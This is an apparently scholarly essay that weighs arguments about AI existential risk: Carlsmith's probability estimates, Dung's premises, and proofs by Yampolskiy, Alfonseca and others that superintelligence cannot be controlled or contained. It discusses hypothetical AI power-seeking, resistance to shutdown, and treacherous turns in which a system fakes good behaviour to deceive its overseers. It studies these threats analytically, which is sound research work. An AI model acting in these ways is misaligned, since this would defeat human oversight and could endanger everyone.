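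Short versions of the argument tend to omit these details. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, condenses it to four claims, one of which is that some capable AI systems will develop goals misaligned with human ones, and drops the comparison with aligned systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, keeps the comparison but calls the systems only "aligned", as Carlsmith does in his own abstract. A reader of either paper could easily take "aligned" to mean aligned under every possible condition, a much more demanding standard than the one in premise 3.

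### Every possible input, or only the ones that arrive

Carlsmith uses *misaligned behaviour* to mean unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. An AI built to make money on the stock market is incompetent but not misaligned if it loses money because it misjudged a share price, whereas it is misaligned if it steals the money.

A system is *fully aligned* if it never behaves this way on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of the universe. Those inputs include whatever the system would observe if a nuclear bomb, an asteroid ten kilometres wide and a bolt of lightning all hit the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond. They don't include tampering with the system's internal workings. Carlsmith compares such tampering to brain surgery on a soldier, whose loyalty nobody expects to survive every possible operation.

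A system is *practically aligned* if it never behaves in a misaligned way on the inputs it will actually receive. Every fully aligned system is practically aligned, but a system can be practically aligned without being fully aligned if the situations that would make it behave dangerously never arise, or if its operators keep it out of them. Practical alignment therefore depends on the system's surroundings as well as its objectives, so the same system might be practically aligned in a closely monitored laboratory but not on the open internet.

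Premise 3 applies the practical standard, but only to power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of them. If such a storm comes, the system is misaligned in practice, and the other town may suffer badly. But the system still meets premise 3's standard, because it isn't breaking into other computers or resisting its operators' attempts to switch it off.

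The practical standard fits the argument because a catastrophe happens only if something actually goes wrong. Carlsmith writes that "it's practical alignment that we care about", though he also values full alignment because people would not have to predict or control what a fully aligned system encounters. He regards an AI that would seize power in *some* possible circumstances as a red flag.

Suppose someone proves that full alignment is unattainable. Every possible APS system would then have at least one possible input on which it would misbehave. The proof wouldn't show that any system will ever receive such an input, so it wouldn't change the probability of premise 3. Carlsmith gave premise 3 only 40% even though he already expected full alignment, at least with respect to power-seeking, to be very difficult.

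The premise depends on how often bad inputs turn up, and the proof shows only that they exist. If a system misbehaves on one input in a trillion, and its inputs arrive at random, the chance of meeting at least one bad input is about 0.1% over a billion inputs and about 63% over a trillion.

The bad input could also be ordinary. For a system planning a treacherous turn, it might be evidence that people can no longer switch the system off, which a successful system could well receive. This is a good reason to worry about practical alignment, but it comes from a hypothesis about the system's objectives, and the theorem doesn't strengthen it.

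Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence has the same limit. He proposes that if an APS system is not fully aligned, and its misbehaviour involves planning towards a problematic objective, we should by default expect it to seek power on some possible inputs as well. He calls this an empirical claim with possible exceptions. The grid controller might plan cleverly to favour one town but never consider plans that involve gaining power, perhaps because training had discouraged such thoughts. Even where the claim holds, the system may or may not meet the inputs that trigger its power-seeking.

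### What certain failure would add

Suppose instead that somebody proves a much stronger result, that control is sure to fail in practice as well. The totals below come from changing some of Carlsmith's 2021 credences and multiplying again, so they are not his own.

| Credences changed | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Premise 3 set to 1 | 13% |
| Premises 3, 4 and 5 set to 1 | 49% |
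| Premises 3, 4 and 5 set to 1, premise 2 lowered to 0.3 | 19% |
| Premises 1 and 2 set to 1, the rest unchanged | 10% |
| Premises 1 to 5 all set to 1 | 95% |

Making premise 3 certain raises the total probability from 5% to 13%. A proof that control is impossible could show that every APS system is misaligned, but it wouldn't make premise 3 certain, because that premise also requires misaligned systems to look attractive to deploy.

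In the strongest sense of "uncontrollable" here, premises 3, 4 and 5 each have a probability of 1, meaning that people want to use unsafe systems, the systems seek power on a huge scale, and nobody manages to stop them. The total probability is then about 49%. It stays below one half mainly because of the 48% chance that such systems won't be feasible by 2070 or that people will lack strong incentives to build them. Premise 6 lowers it slightly further.

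For readers who consider the first two premises already settled, the estimate of the risk depends almost entirely on how likely control is to fail. They should put the risk at about 10% on Carlsmith's own figures for control, and at 95% if control is certain to fail.

A proof of uncontrollability might also affect whether people build APS systems, since fewer investors, governments and engineers would want them if they all believed the proof. If that lowered premise 2 from 80% to 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would fall from 49% to about 19%, which is still more than three times the original 5%. Premise 2 would have to fall to about 8% to bring the total back to 5%.

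Such a belief could lower the probability of premise 2 only to a limited extent, because Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. He compares APS systems to flammable tables. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there is an incentive to make flammable tables even though nobody wants them to burn. Similarly, companies might want an AI that does research or runs a business and find that the easiest way to build one produces a strategic planner. Belief in the danger would reduce the risk only if it led people to give up those uses or pay for a safer method.

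### Why the premises move together

The table changes some premises while holding others fixed, which shows what each contributes but is unrealistic as a forecast. The multiplication is exact only if each credence accounts for everything the earlier premises imply. Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 assumes a world where safe systems are much harder to build. If they were impossible to build, damage on that scale would presumably be more likely. But people who knew this would also be more suspicious of any system that looked safe, which would make premise 3 less likely.

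The premises can also share a cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to handle AI carefully or carelessly. In a careful world, premise 4 has a 40% chance of being true, and premise 5 has a 10% chance given premise 4. In a careless world, the figures are 90% and 70%. The averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's credences, and multiplying them gives a 26% chance that both premises are true.

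The correct answer is 33.5%. A trillion-dollar disaster is much more common in the careless world, so once one has happened, the world is probably careless, and the chance of premise 5 should rise from 40% to about 52%. Anyone who omits this adjustment will underestimate the risk. With these invented figures, Carlsmith's total would rise from 5% to between 6% and 7%.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith wrote that he had been thinking of revising his probability for premise 5 for this sort of reason. If power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage, full disempowerment may be much more likely to follow than he had allowed. Raising premise 5 to 80% would alone bring the overall probability to about 10%.

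### Do six premises make the estimate too low?

Soares objects to the method more generally, because people who want to appear reasonably uncertain tend to give each step of an argument a probability near 50%. Going from three steps to six then lowers the overall probability from about 12.5% to about 1.6%, even if nobody has learned anything new about AI. He suspects that Carlsmith's 5%, which lies between the two, mostly reflects this habit.

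He tried the exercise on himself. He gave the premises in a three-premise version of the argument probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick estimates for all six premises multiply to about 69%. Dividing the same claim more finely lowered his result by eight percentage points, and he thinks both results are too low.

Soares suggests making the later probabilities more extreme. If the first few steps of someone's prediction have come true, that person was probably right about something important, so the remaining steps deserve more confidence. He also suggests trying an argument in which survival requires several things to go right. For example, humanity might need twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would give only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that survival doesn't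 clearly require all three, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem.

Carlsmith had foreseen the complaint. In an appendix he reduces the argument to three premises:

1. APS systems become feasible by 2070 (65%).
2. Practically aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive (35%).
3. Deployed misaligned systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%).

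The product is again about 5%. The second figure is 35% instead of 40% because this version no longer assumes strong incentives to build the systems. Without those incentives, a risky system has to look better before anyone deploys it.

This shows that a 5% estimate doesn't require six premises, but it is a weak check on the number because the calculations aren't independent. Carlsmith says he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions.

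His better reply is that some predictions require several separate things to happen. Someone is very unlikely to win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, even if all of that is stated as a single premise. A good argument should have as many steps as there are real uncertainties. For AI catastrophe, Carlsmith thinks three steps is close to the minimum: the systems must be built, alignment must be a real problem, and people must fail to solve it and be ruined as a result. Reasonable people can be unsure about each step for different reasons.

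The objection is a reason to suspect that 5% is somewhat low, but it can't explain most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. In the three-premise version, they are fairly close on whether the systems will arrive, at 65% and 85%. Their figures for the other two premises multiply to 7% for Carlsmith and about 90% for Soares, so nearly all of the disagreement is about control and its consequences.

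Carlsmith and Soares disagree mainly about whether people will get useful warnings. Carlsmith expects years of work with systems advanced enough to reveal the real problems, and he thinks a disaster that killed 50 million people would provoke research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares doubts that there will be many such warnings, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage is probably not far from being able to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, citing the response to the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith finds that example instructive, but points out that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island, produced a strong reaction.

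People who use the same steps can still reach different answers, some of them even lower. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% when he chose his own figures before looking at Carlsmith's. On reflection he raised this to about 4%, and he attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith's estimate to his greater optimism about remedies.

### Dung's argument: flat predictions instead of credences

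The philosopher Leonard Dung, whose argument Thorstad cites as a relative of Carlsmith's, argues for a much bolder conclusion: AI *will* permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His five premises say that, by then:

1. Humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity can build such AI, it will.
3. If such AI exists, some of it will be misaligned.
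4. If misaligned AI of this kind exists, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed.

The third and fourth premises are about control. The fifth is true almost by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried. Carlsmith gives people a 60% chance of stopping the problem after a trillion-dollar disaster. Dung's argument doesn't include a similar chance at the end, so any doubt that the AI would succeed has to go into his first premise.

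The premises are worded as unqualified predictions, but Dung argues that alignment is hard, not that it is impossible. He thinks it is hard to specify what people want, and hard to make sure a system keeps pursuing it in new situations. Like Yudkowsky, he expects that there will be no second try and that the number of developers will grow. A single failure among them would make the third premise true. He accepts that alignment might be easy, or that methods developed on weaker systems might work on stronger ones, but he considers this relatively unlikely.

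Dung invites readers to put their own probabilities on the premises and treat the product as a lower bound on the risk. On this reading, the argument needs high probabilities but not certainty. If the fifth premise is nearly certain and the other four are equally probable, each of the four needs a probability of about 84% for the product to reach 50%. His case therefore depends on control being likely to fail, which is a stronger claim than Carlsmith needs but much weaker than the claim that control is impossible.

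The two control premises are also in tension, as Thorstad's criticism shows. Hardly any system will have exactly the goals its designers wanted, so if any undesirable goal counts as misalignment, Dung's third premise is very likely true. But an AI could be misaligned in this sense just by caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which would give it no obvious reason to overthrow humanity. If "misaligned" instead means caring so little about human beings that taking over the world seems worthwhile, the fourth premise becomes more plausible, but the third becomes harder to establish.

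Carlsmith avoids part of this difficulty, because his premise 3 is about seeking power and not about every flaw in a system's goals. He still has to explain why a flawed system would seek enough power to disempower everyone, and Thorstad thinks instrumental convergence is too weak to do that. Power may well help an agent reach its goals, but it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone that much of it. Money would help most people with their plans, yet few of them would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

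Dung answers a similar objection by arguing that people who care about others are, in effect, aligned with them. An AI with many competing drives might have restraints, but nothing ensures that they would favour humans. Current training methods may also produce systems that pursue a fixed set of goals more single-mindedly than people do.

Thorstad also reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that such models can recognise when an instruction isn't meant to override everything else, but weaker evidence about what they would do with real power, since a system planning a treacherous turn would give the same answer.

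Carlsmith's figures leave room for Thorstad's doubts. He gives premises 4 and 5 a joint probability of only 26%, and a reader who found Thorstad convincing could halve the probability of each, which would reduce the overall probability from 5% to a little over 1%. A proof that nobody can control an advanced AI wouldn't settle this disagreement, because an AI can be uncontrollable and still have no interest in taking over.

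## The case that control is impossible, and what its proofs show

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Carlsmith all treat control as a problem that is solvable in principle. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that it isn't, and that researchers assume it is without having shown it. He makes the same case in the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

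He concentrates on the case he considers hardest, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself to become more capable, and he thinks progress in AI will eventually force people to face it. He accepts that a tic-tac-toe program that never changes is "in every sense fully controllable", and leaves most of the cases in between to later work.

### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

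| Kind of control | What the car does | Yampolskiy's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway | No machine can obey every order |
| Implicit | Pulls over at the first safe place | Guarantees neither safety nor control |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop | Guarantees neither safety nor control |
| Delegated | Takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would be good for them | The machine is in charge |

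He models his argument against explicit control on the liar paradox, the puzzle about the sentence "This sentence is false". Suppose someone gives an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order. He concludes that the AI is uncontrolled either way.

The paradox of the self-contradictory order does show that no machine can obey every possible order. But it applies equally to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which is Yampolskiy's own example of explicit control and which nobody regards as out of control. A system can reply that it can't follow such an order and then carry on as before. If control means keeping an AI's behaviour within what its overseers intend, a self-contradictory order expresses no coherent intention for the AI to violate.

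Yampolskiy's objection to delegated control is more serious. He considers Yudkowsky's old proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He points out that the AI would then be serving an idealised humanity, whose values might be alien to people alive now and might even favour an end to human reproduction. That is a good reason not to hand every decision to an AI on these terms, but it doesn't count against an AI with a narrower job.

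Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes, and Yampolskiy offers no separate proof against them. He says they trade safety against control without guaranteeing either. He also writes that developers could find a balance by giving up some capability, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk". Most people who worry about AI would welcome that result.

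### How much depends on "fully"

Yampolskiy claims to prove that people cannot have both safety and control "with 100% certainty". Many of the limits he collects from other fields have a similar qualification. He uses "unpredictability" to mean that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, and "unexplainability" to mean that, for some decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. Unverifiability means that checking software or an intelligent agent gives at best a high probability that it is correct.

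In his proof of unpredictability, Yampolskiy argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But overseers don't need to predict every decision. For control, it is often enough to predict the limits on what a system will do. A weak chess player can't predict a strong chess program's next move, but can be sure it will be legal because the program's designers allow no others. Yampolskiy also accepts that people could still make statistical predictions that are better than chance.

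He also cites a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby as showing that a successful regulator must contain a model of whatever it regulates. He argues that people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model it. But in the wording he quotes, the theorem is about regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple", so it doesn't establish that a cruder regulator must fail. A fuse, for example, contains no model of the appliances in a house, but it still cuts the current when they draw too much.

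Some items in the collection are reasons to expect difficulty rather than impossibility results. In the section on shutdown, for example, Yampolskiy reports that advanced systems may resist being shut down and that the proposed remedies have weaknesses.

To get from "not fully controllable" to "not controllable enough", he needs another premise. He supplies it in the 2020 version, where he writes that for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". Someone may reasonably demand a far lower risk from a superintelligence than from an airliner, but no theorem establishes that only zero is acceptable. (Yampolskiy also argues that any remaining risk must lead to failure eventually, which is a separate claim about time.)

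In the conclusion of the 2022 version, Yampolskiy writes that advanced systems "can never be fully controllable" and will always carry some risk. He also makes a stronger claim, in-principle uncontrollability, when he writes of a safe superintelligence that "no such design is possible". The stronger claim doesn't follow from the weaker one.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* has the same difficulty. Haider defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario, and gives five reasons why this is unattainable. One is the "Disobey!" paradox. Another is that nobody can reduce ethics to rules, so a self-driving car will meet dilemmas its programmers didn't foresee. Human drivers also meet dilemmas nobody foresaw, and few people would call them uncontrollable for that reason. A third is that several designs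 for an AI that accepts shutdown have failed on paper or in simulation. These failures show that those designs are inadequate, but they don't rule out others.

Haider calls containment "fundamentally unsolvable" and then recommends monitoring, human oversight and other measures to "reduce risks to manageable levels". The recommendation makes sense only if imperfect control can be good enough.

### The proof about harmful programs

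The most careful version of the impossibility argument comes from computer science. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues) presents the same proof in its 2016 preprint and its 2021 journal version. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result about the *halting problem*, the problem of telling whether a program will eventually finish or run forever.

It is often obvious whether a program will finish. One that counts down from ten will, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number will not. In 1936 Turing proved that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program and every input. If there were such a procedure, called Halt, a programmer could write a program called Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If Halt outputs yes, Contrary runs forever, and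 if Halt outputs no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, either output from Halt is wrong, so Halt cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would make Halt possible after all:

1. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) always finishes and correctly answers whether running program R on data D will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then runs a routine that does harm humans.
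3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T finishes. It therefore harms humans if T halts on I, and otherwise does not.
4. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. Its answer also reveals whether T halts on I.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is correct. To apply it to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable".

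In the proof, a containment method must stop the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and must allow it to act otherwise. Without the second requirement, containment would be trivial, because a method could simply block every program. The proof rules out a method that sorts all programs perfectly into harmful and harmless.

The journal version is more cautious than the preprint. The preprint's abstract calls containment impossible in principle, while the journal abstract says this only of "total containment". The journal version adds that computer scientists often handle undecidable problems with approximate solutions, and that the best case would be an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. An error rate that small would be good enough for nearly any purpose.

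The press release was titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, so readers could easily have missed the narrower result in its text, that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world.

### From every program to one program

The proof establishes this:

*For every checker, there is some program that it fails to judge correctly.*

A pessimist needs something more like this:

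*There is some program that every checker fails to judge correctly.*

The first doesn't imply the second, just as the fact that every key fails to open some lock doesn't imply that some lock has no key. The second is false if a checker only has to be right about one program. Any given program, run on given data, either harms people or doesn't, so either a checker that always answers "harmful" or one that always answers "harmless" is right about it.

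Perhaps nobody knows which one. The mathematician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and that a machine could list, leaves some truths unproved. Some of these truths are about programs, so for any such set there is a harmless program it can't prove harmless. Stronger axioms may settle that case while leaving others open, so Gödel's result doesn't produce a program that is beyond every possible proof either.

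Even a program that defeats all known methods may be harmless. Let T search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians have believed since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved this claim, called Goldbach's conjecture. HaltHarm, built from this T, will hurt people only if the conjecture is false. If it is true, the program will search forever and never reach the harmful routine, whether or not anyone finds a proof. People can also stay safe without settling the conjecture, by not running the program.

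Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) point out in their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Likewise, even if no procedure can determine whether every program is safe, engineers may be able to determine it for a particular program, especially since they choose how to write it. Yampolskiy concedes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs".

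An example in Alfonseca and colleagues also shows the gap. A "busy beaver" is a simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible, for its number of internal states, before it halts. No general method identifies busy beavers of every size. In 2021 the best five-state machine known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others behaved so irregularly that nobody had proved they would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, and settling machines with only five states took decades, so the example gives no reason to expect that checking a superintelligence will be easy.

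Alfonseca and colleagues recognise the limit of their result. They write that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. It is not obvious whether similar confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and "computability theory cannot answer this question".

### A checker that is allowed not to know

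A checker can avoid the contradiction in the proof if it has two possible answers, "safe" and "cannot tell". It must never call a harmful program safe, but it may answer "cannot tell" for a harmless one.

Suppose a program controls a pump that gives a patient a drug, and more than 100 units in one run would be harmful. A checker reads the program's text. If every loop has a fixed number of repetitions, the checker calculates the largest amount the program could release, assuming the worst wherever the program could take more than one path. It returns "safe" if that amount is at most 100, and "cannot tell" in all other cases.

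| Program | Largest possible release | Answer | The truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 20 times: release 2 units | 40 | Safe | Harmless |
| Repeat 10 times: (repeat 5 times: release 3 units) | 150 | Cannot tell | Harmful |
| Repeat 60 times: release 2 units if the patient's reading is high, otherwise 1 | 120 | Cannot tell | Harmless if the reading is high 40 times or fewer |
| Search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, then release 500 units | No bound found | Cannot tell | Nobody knows |

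This checker always finishes, and its answer "safe" is always correct, provided that the pump works as described. A hospital that runs only the approved programs will never give an overdose this way. Turing's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker doesn't have to judge the Goldbach program. But the hospital has to give up some harmless programs, such as the third one for many patients.

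Real tools do much better than this. "Proving Program Termination" (2011), by the computer scientists Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko, describes programs that try to prove that other programs finish. One basic technique is to find a quantity that shrinks each time a loop repeats but can't fall below zero, so the loop must end even if the code doesn't fix the number of repetitions. The tools may fail to find an answer, but they have worked on industrial software such as Windows device drivers, which let the operating system communicate with hardware.

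These tools show that an undecidable problem can have a useful partial solution, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Engineers write device drivers with a definite purpose and a readable structure, while a neural network consists of billions of numbers set by training. "Harms humans" also lacks the exact definition that "finishes" has. A proof that an AI's advice will never hurt anybody would need a mathematical description of the people who receive it. Today's methods are more likely to establish narrower facts, such as that a program never sends data outside a certain network.

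### Finite memory and machines that halt

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *M* bits of memory can be in at most 2<sup>*M*</sup> states. If it receives no further input and makes no random choices, it must either halt within that many steps or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. So in principle, running it for 2<sup>*M*</sup> steps is enough to decide whether it halts.

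The proof of impossibility doesn't apply to machines with finite memory, but checking all their possible states is hopeless in practice. A machine with only 300 bits of memory, about enough to store a short sentence, has roughly 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no verifier can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They conclude that developers should design systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to check whatever training produces, and they propose building AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. A version of the paper appeared in Scientific Reports in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

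An ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes. Its output can then go to a judge, a second program that decides whether the output is acceptable. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a harmless default answer. Melo and colleagues point out that everything the system returns then meets the judge's standard, even if nobody verifies the network itself.

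This arrangement can fail when a network becomes part of an agent, which runs the network repeatedly and acts on the results. The agent may never finish, and a judge that examines one output at a time may miss harm that comes from a sequence of outputs. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps. They suggest around 2<sup>80</sup> steps as a tractable limit for the analysis. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about two weeks to complete that many.

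As Melo and colleagues say, guaranteeing that a program halts does not guarantee that it behaves well. It can do a great deal of harm and then stop, or give advice whose effects appear only months later. The system's outputs would be safe if the judge correctly recognised everything people would object to, but writing such a judge is hard and is a large part of the original problem. Rice's theorem is the general result that no procedure decides any non-trivial property of what programs compute. The proposal shows that this result does not rule out building an AI with guaranteed properties.

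### Systems that rewrite themselves

Defenders of the impossibility view reply that a superintelligence won't stay within a class of programs that can be checked. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricting programs and inputs "cannot be useful" for a superintelligence. They reason that people want one for problems such as epidemics and climate change, so it will need powerful sensors, the state of the world as input, and a programming language that can express any program.

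The point about language is weak. People also write device drivers in such languages, and the pump programs would be just as easy to check in one. A system that can run any program also needn't run every program. CSER gives the example of a person with pencil and paper, who could in principle carry out any computation but chooses computations for a reason. Developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, or one that runs them only in isolation and with a time limit.

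The argument about usefulness is stronger. An AI that had to prove every action harmless might act too slowly or too rarely to be worth building, and its developers might lose to less careful competitors. This is a claim about usefulness and incentives, and nobody has derived it from Turing's theorem.

Self-modification makes the reply stronger, since a certificate for the current program may not apply to a modified version. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to prove a theorem to this effect in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint from the Universitat Jaume I in Spain. The paper treats self-modification as a rule that takes one program and produces the next, and argues that no algorithm can determine from a system's present certificate whether a safety property will survive the next change. The proof applies Rice's theorem again,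 this time to the property of staying safe under modification.

Gumbau Mezquita also replies to Melo and colleagues that even if every machine is finite, no guarantee can cover them all. This follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, that no procedure can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. Restricting AI to finite machines therefore makes it possible in principle to check one machine at a time, but not to certify in advance whatever the AI may turn itself into.

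The preprint grants that people can verify one fixed system at one moment. That is enough for a different approach that doesn't require predicting what the AI will become. A separate program, the gate, holds back each new version until a checker approves it. If the first version is safe, the checker never approves an unsafe version, and no version can get around the gate, then every later version that passes the gate is also safe.

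In the pump example, the system can still change in the meantime. A new version might release 3 units 30 times instead of 2 units 20 times, and a later one might follow a completely different schedule. The gate lets these versions through as long as the checker can prove they release no more than 100 units. It will also reject some excellent improvements because the checker can't prove them safe. Gumbau Mezquita calls methods of this kind "mandatory structural sacrifices", since each gives up some generality, speed or exactness. That seems right, but the theorem doesn't establish that the sacrifice is too great.

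The last of the three suppositions is the most doubtful, because Bostrom's objections to confinement apply fully to the gate. They are reasons to think failure is more likely, but they don't follow from undecidability.

Gumbau Mezquita and Yampolskiy both add that whoever supervises a general AI must be at least as capable as the AI, so the supervisor will need a supervisor of its own. The supervisor does sometimes need to be that capable, for instance when it must judge whether a new scientific theory is a trick. But checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. The AI could find a proof that its next version is safe, and a simple program could check each line.

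Haider describes a deeper obstacle to this plan, based on a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. In the example, an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. It plans to build a more powerful successor that follows the same policy. To trust the successor's proofs in general, it would have to prove that its own system of proof is reliable, which Löb's theorem shows is impossible for any consistent system of the relevant kind. This is a problem for an AI that has to endorse its successor's reasoning in general, but less of a problem for a gate that checks a limit on the successor's actions, because the limit can hold even if the reasoning behind the actions is bad.

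### Counting the ways to go wrong

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues from the limits of evidence instead of the limits of computation. His *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025) is a general version of his 2024 paper in the journal *AI & Society*, in which he calls alignment a fool's errand. Researchers must infer what a language model has learned largely from how it behaves, and any finite record of behaviour fits infinitely many rules.

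Suppose a model has been helpful in 10,000 test conversations. It may have learned the rule "always be helpful", or it may have learned to be helpful until conversation 10,001 and harmful afterwards, or until conversation 10,002, and so on without end. The test results fit all of these rules equally well. One of the rules is good and infinitely many are bad, and Arvan concludes that misalignment is far more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect.

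The first part of the argument is correct and a good reason not to treat tests as proof. The conclusion about probability doesn't follow, because the number of possible rules doesn't determine how likely each one is. Someone could give the good rule a probability of 90% and the bad ones 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, which add up to the remaining 10%. By the same reasoning, the next emerald anyone digs up would almost certainly not be green, since infinitely many rules fit all the green emeralds found so far and predict another colour for the next one.

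The possibility of a treacherous turn is a specific reason to take one of the bad rules seriously. How much weight that reason deserves depends on how training shapes a model's goals and whether researchers can detect those goals other than by watching its behaviour.

Yampolskiy makes a similar counting argument. He says safe designs are a tiny minority of all possible minds, so the chance of getting one by luck on the first attempt is "infinitely small". Nearly all possible arrangements of metal can't fly either, but aircraft designers don't choose among them at random. AI developers also select their designs, but mostly by visible behaviour, which a deceptive system could fake.

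Arvan's conclusion is also narrower than "control is impossible", if control includes restraint. In the subtitle of his 2024 paper, he describes controlling misaligned language models as the best anyone can hope for. He thinks people can't reliably give these systems the right goals, so they have to limit what the systems do instead.

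## Whether imperfect control must fail in the end

The impossibility proofs don't rule out control that carries a small risk of failure. Yampolskiy replies that even a small risk is too large, because people would have to keep a superintelligence under control for as long as it exists. A slight chance of failure each year looks tolerable over a decade, but the risk accumulates over centuries, and a catastrophic failure may leave nobody to correct it. If he is right, imperfect control will eventually fail, though we can't know when.

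This is the strongest argument that control without a perfect guarantee will probably fail. Whether it works depends on how the yearly risk changes over time.

### How yearly risks accumulate

The *hazard rate* for a year is the chance that control fails during that year, provided that it has not failed before. Only catastrophic failures count here, the kind that nobody can put right afterwards. If the hazard rate in year *t* is *h*<sub>*t*</sub>, the chance that control lasts for *T* years is

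(1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *h*<sub>*T*</sub>)

If the hazard is the same every year, the results are as follows.

| Hazard per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

If the hazard stays constant and above zero, Yampolskiy is right that control will eventually fail, because even 0.9999 multiplied by itself enough times gets arbitrarily close to zero. But failure may be far off. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, control has about a 96% chance of lasting from 2026 to 2070, the last year Carlsmith's argument covers.

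The hazard might also fall. Suppose it is 1% in the first year and drops by a tenth every year after that, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. These hazards add up to only 10%, even if the series never ends, so the chance that control lasts for ever is about 90%, although it could fail in any year.

If no year's hazard is 100%, control has a positive chance of lasting forever if and only if the hazards have a finite sum. If the sum is finite, there is a year after which the remaining hazards total less than one half. The chance of any failure after that year is then also less than one half, and control has some chance of getting that far. If the sum is infinite, control is certain to fail eventually. The chance of getting through a year with hazard *h* is 1 − *h*, which is never more than e<sup>−*h*</sup>. The chance of lasting *T* years is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the first *T*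 hazards, which shrinks to zero as the sum grows.

Control can have a positive chance of lasting and still be likely to fail. If the hazard is 95% in the first year and zero after that, the sum of the yearly hazards is finite, but control has only a 5% chance of lasting. Yudkowsky's view is close to this, since he puts most of the danger in the first critical try, so his pessimism doesn't depend on small risks accumulating.

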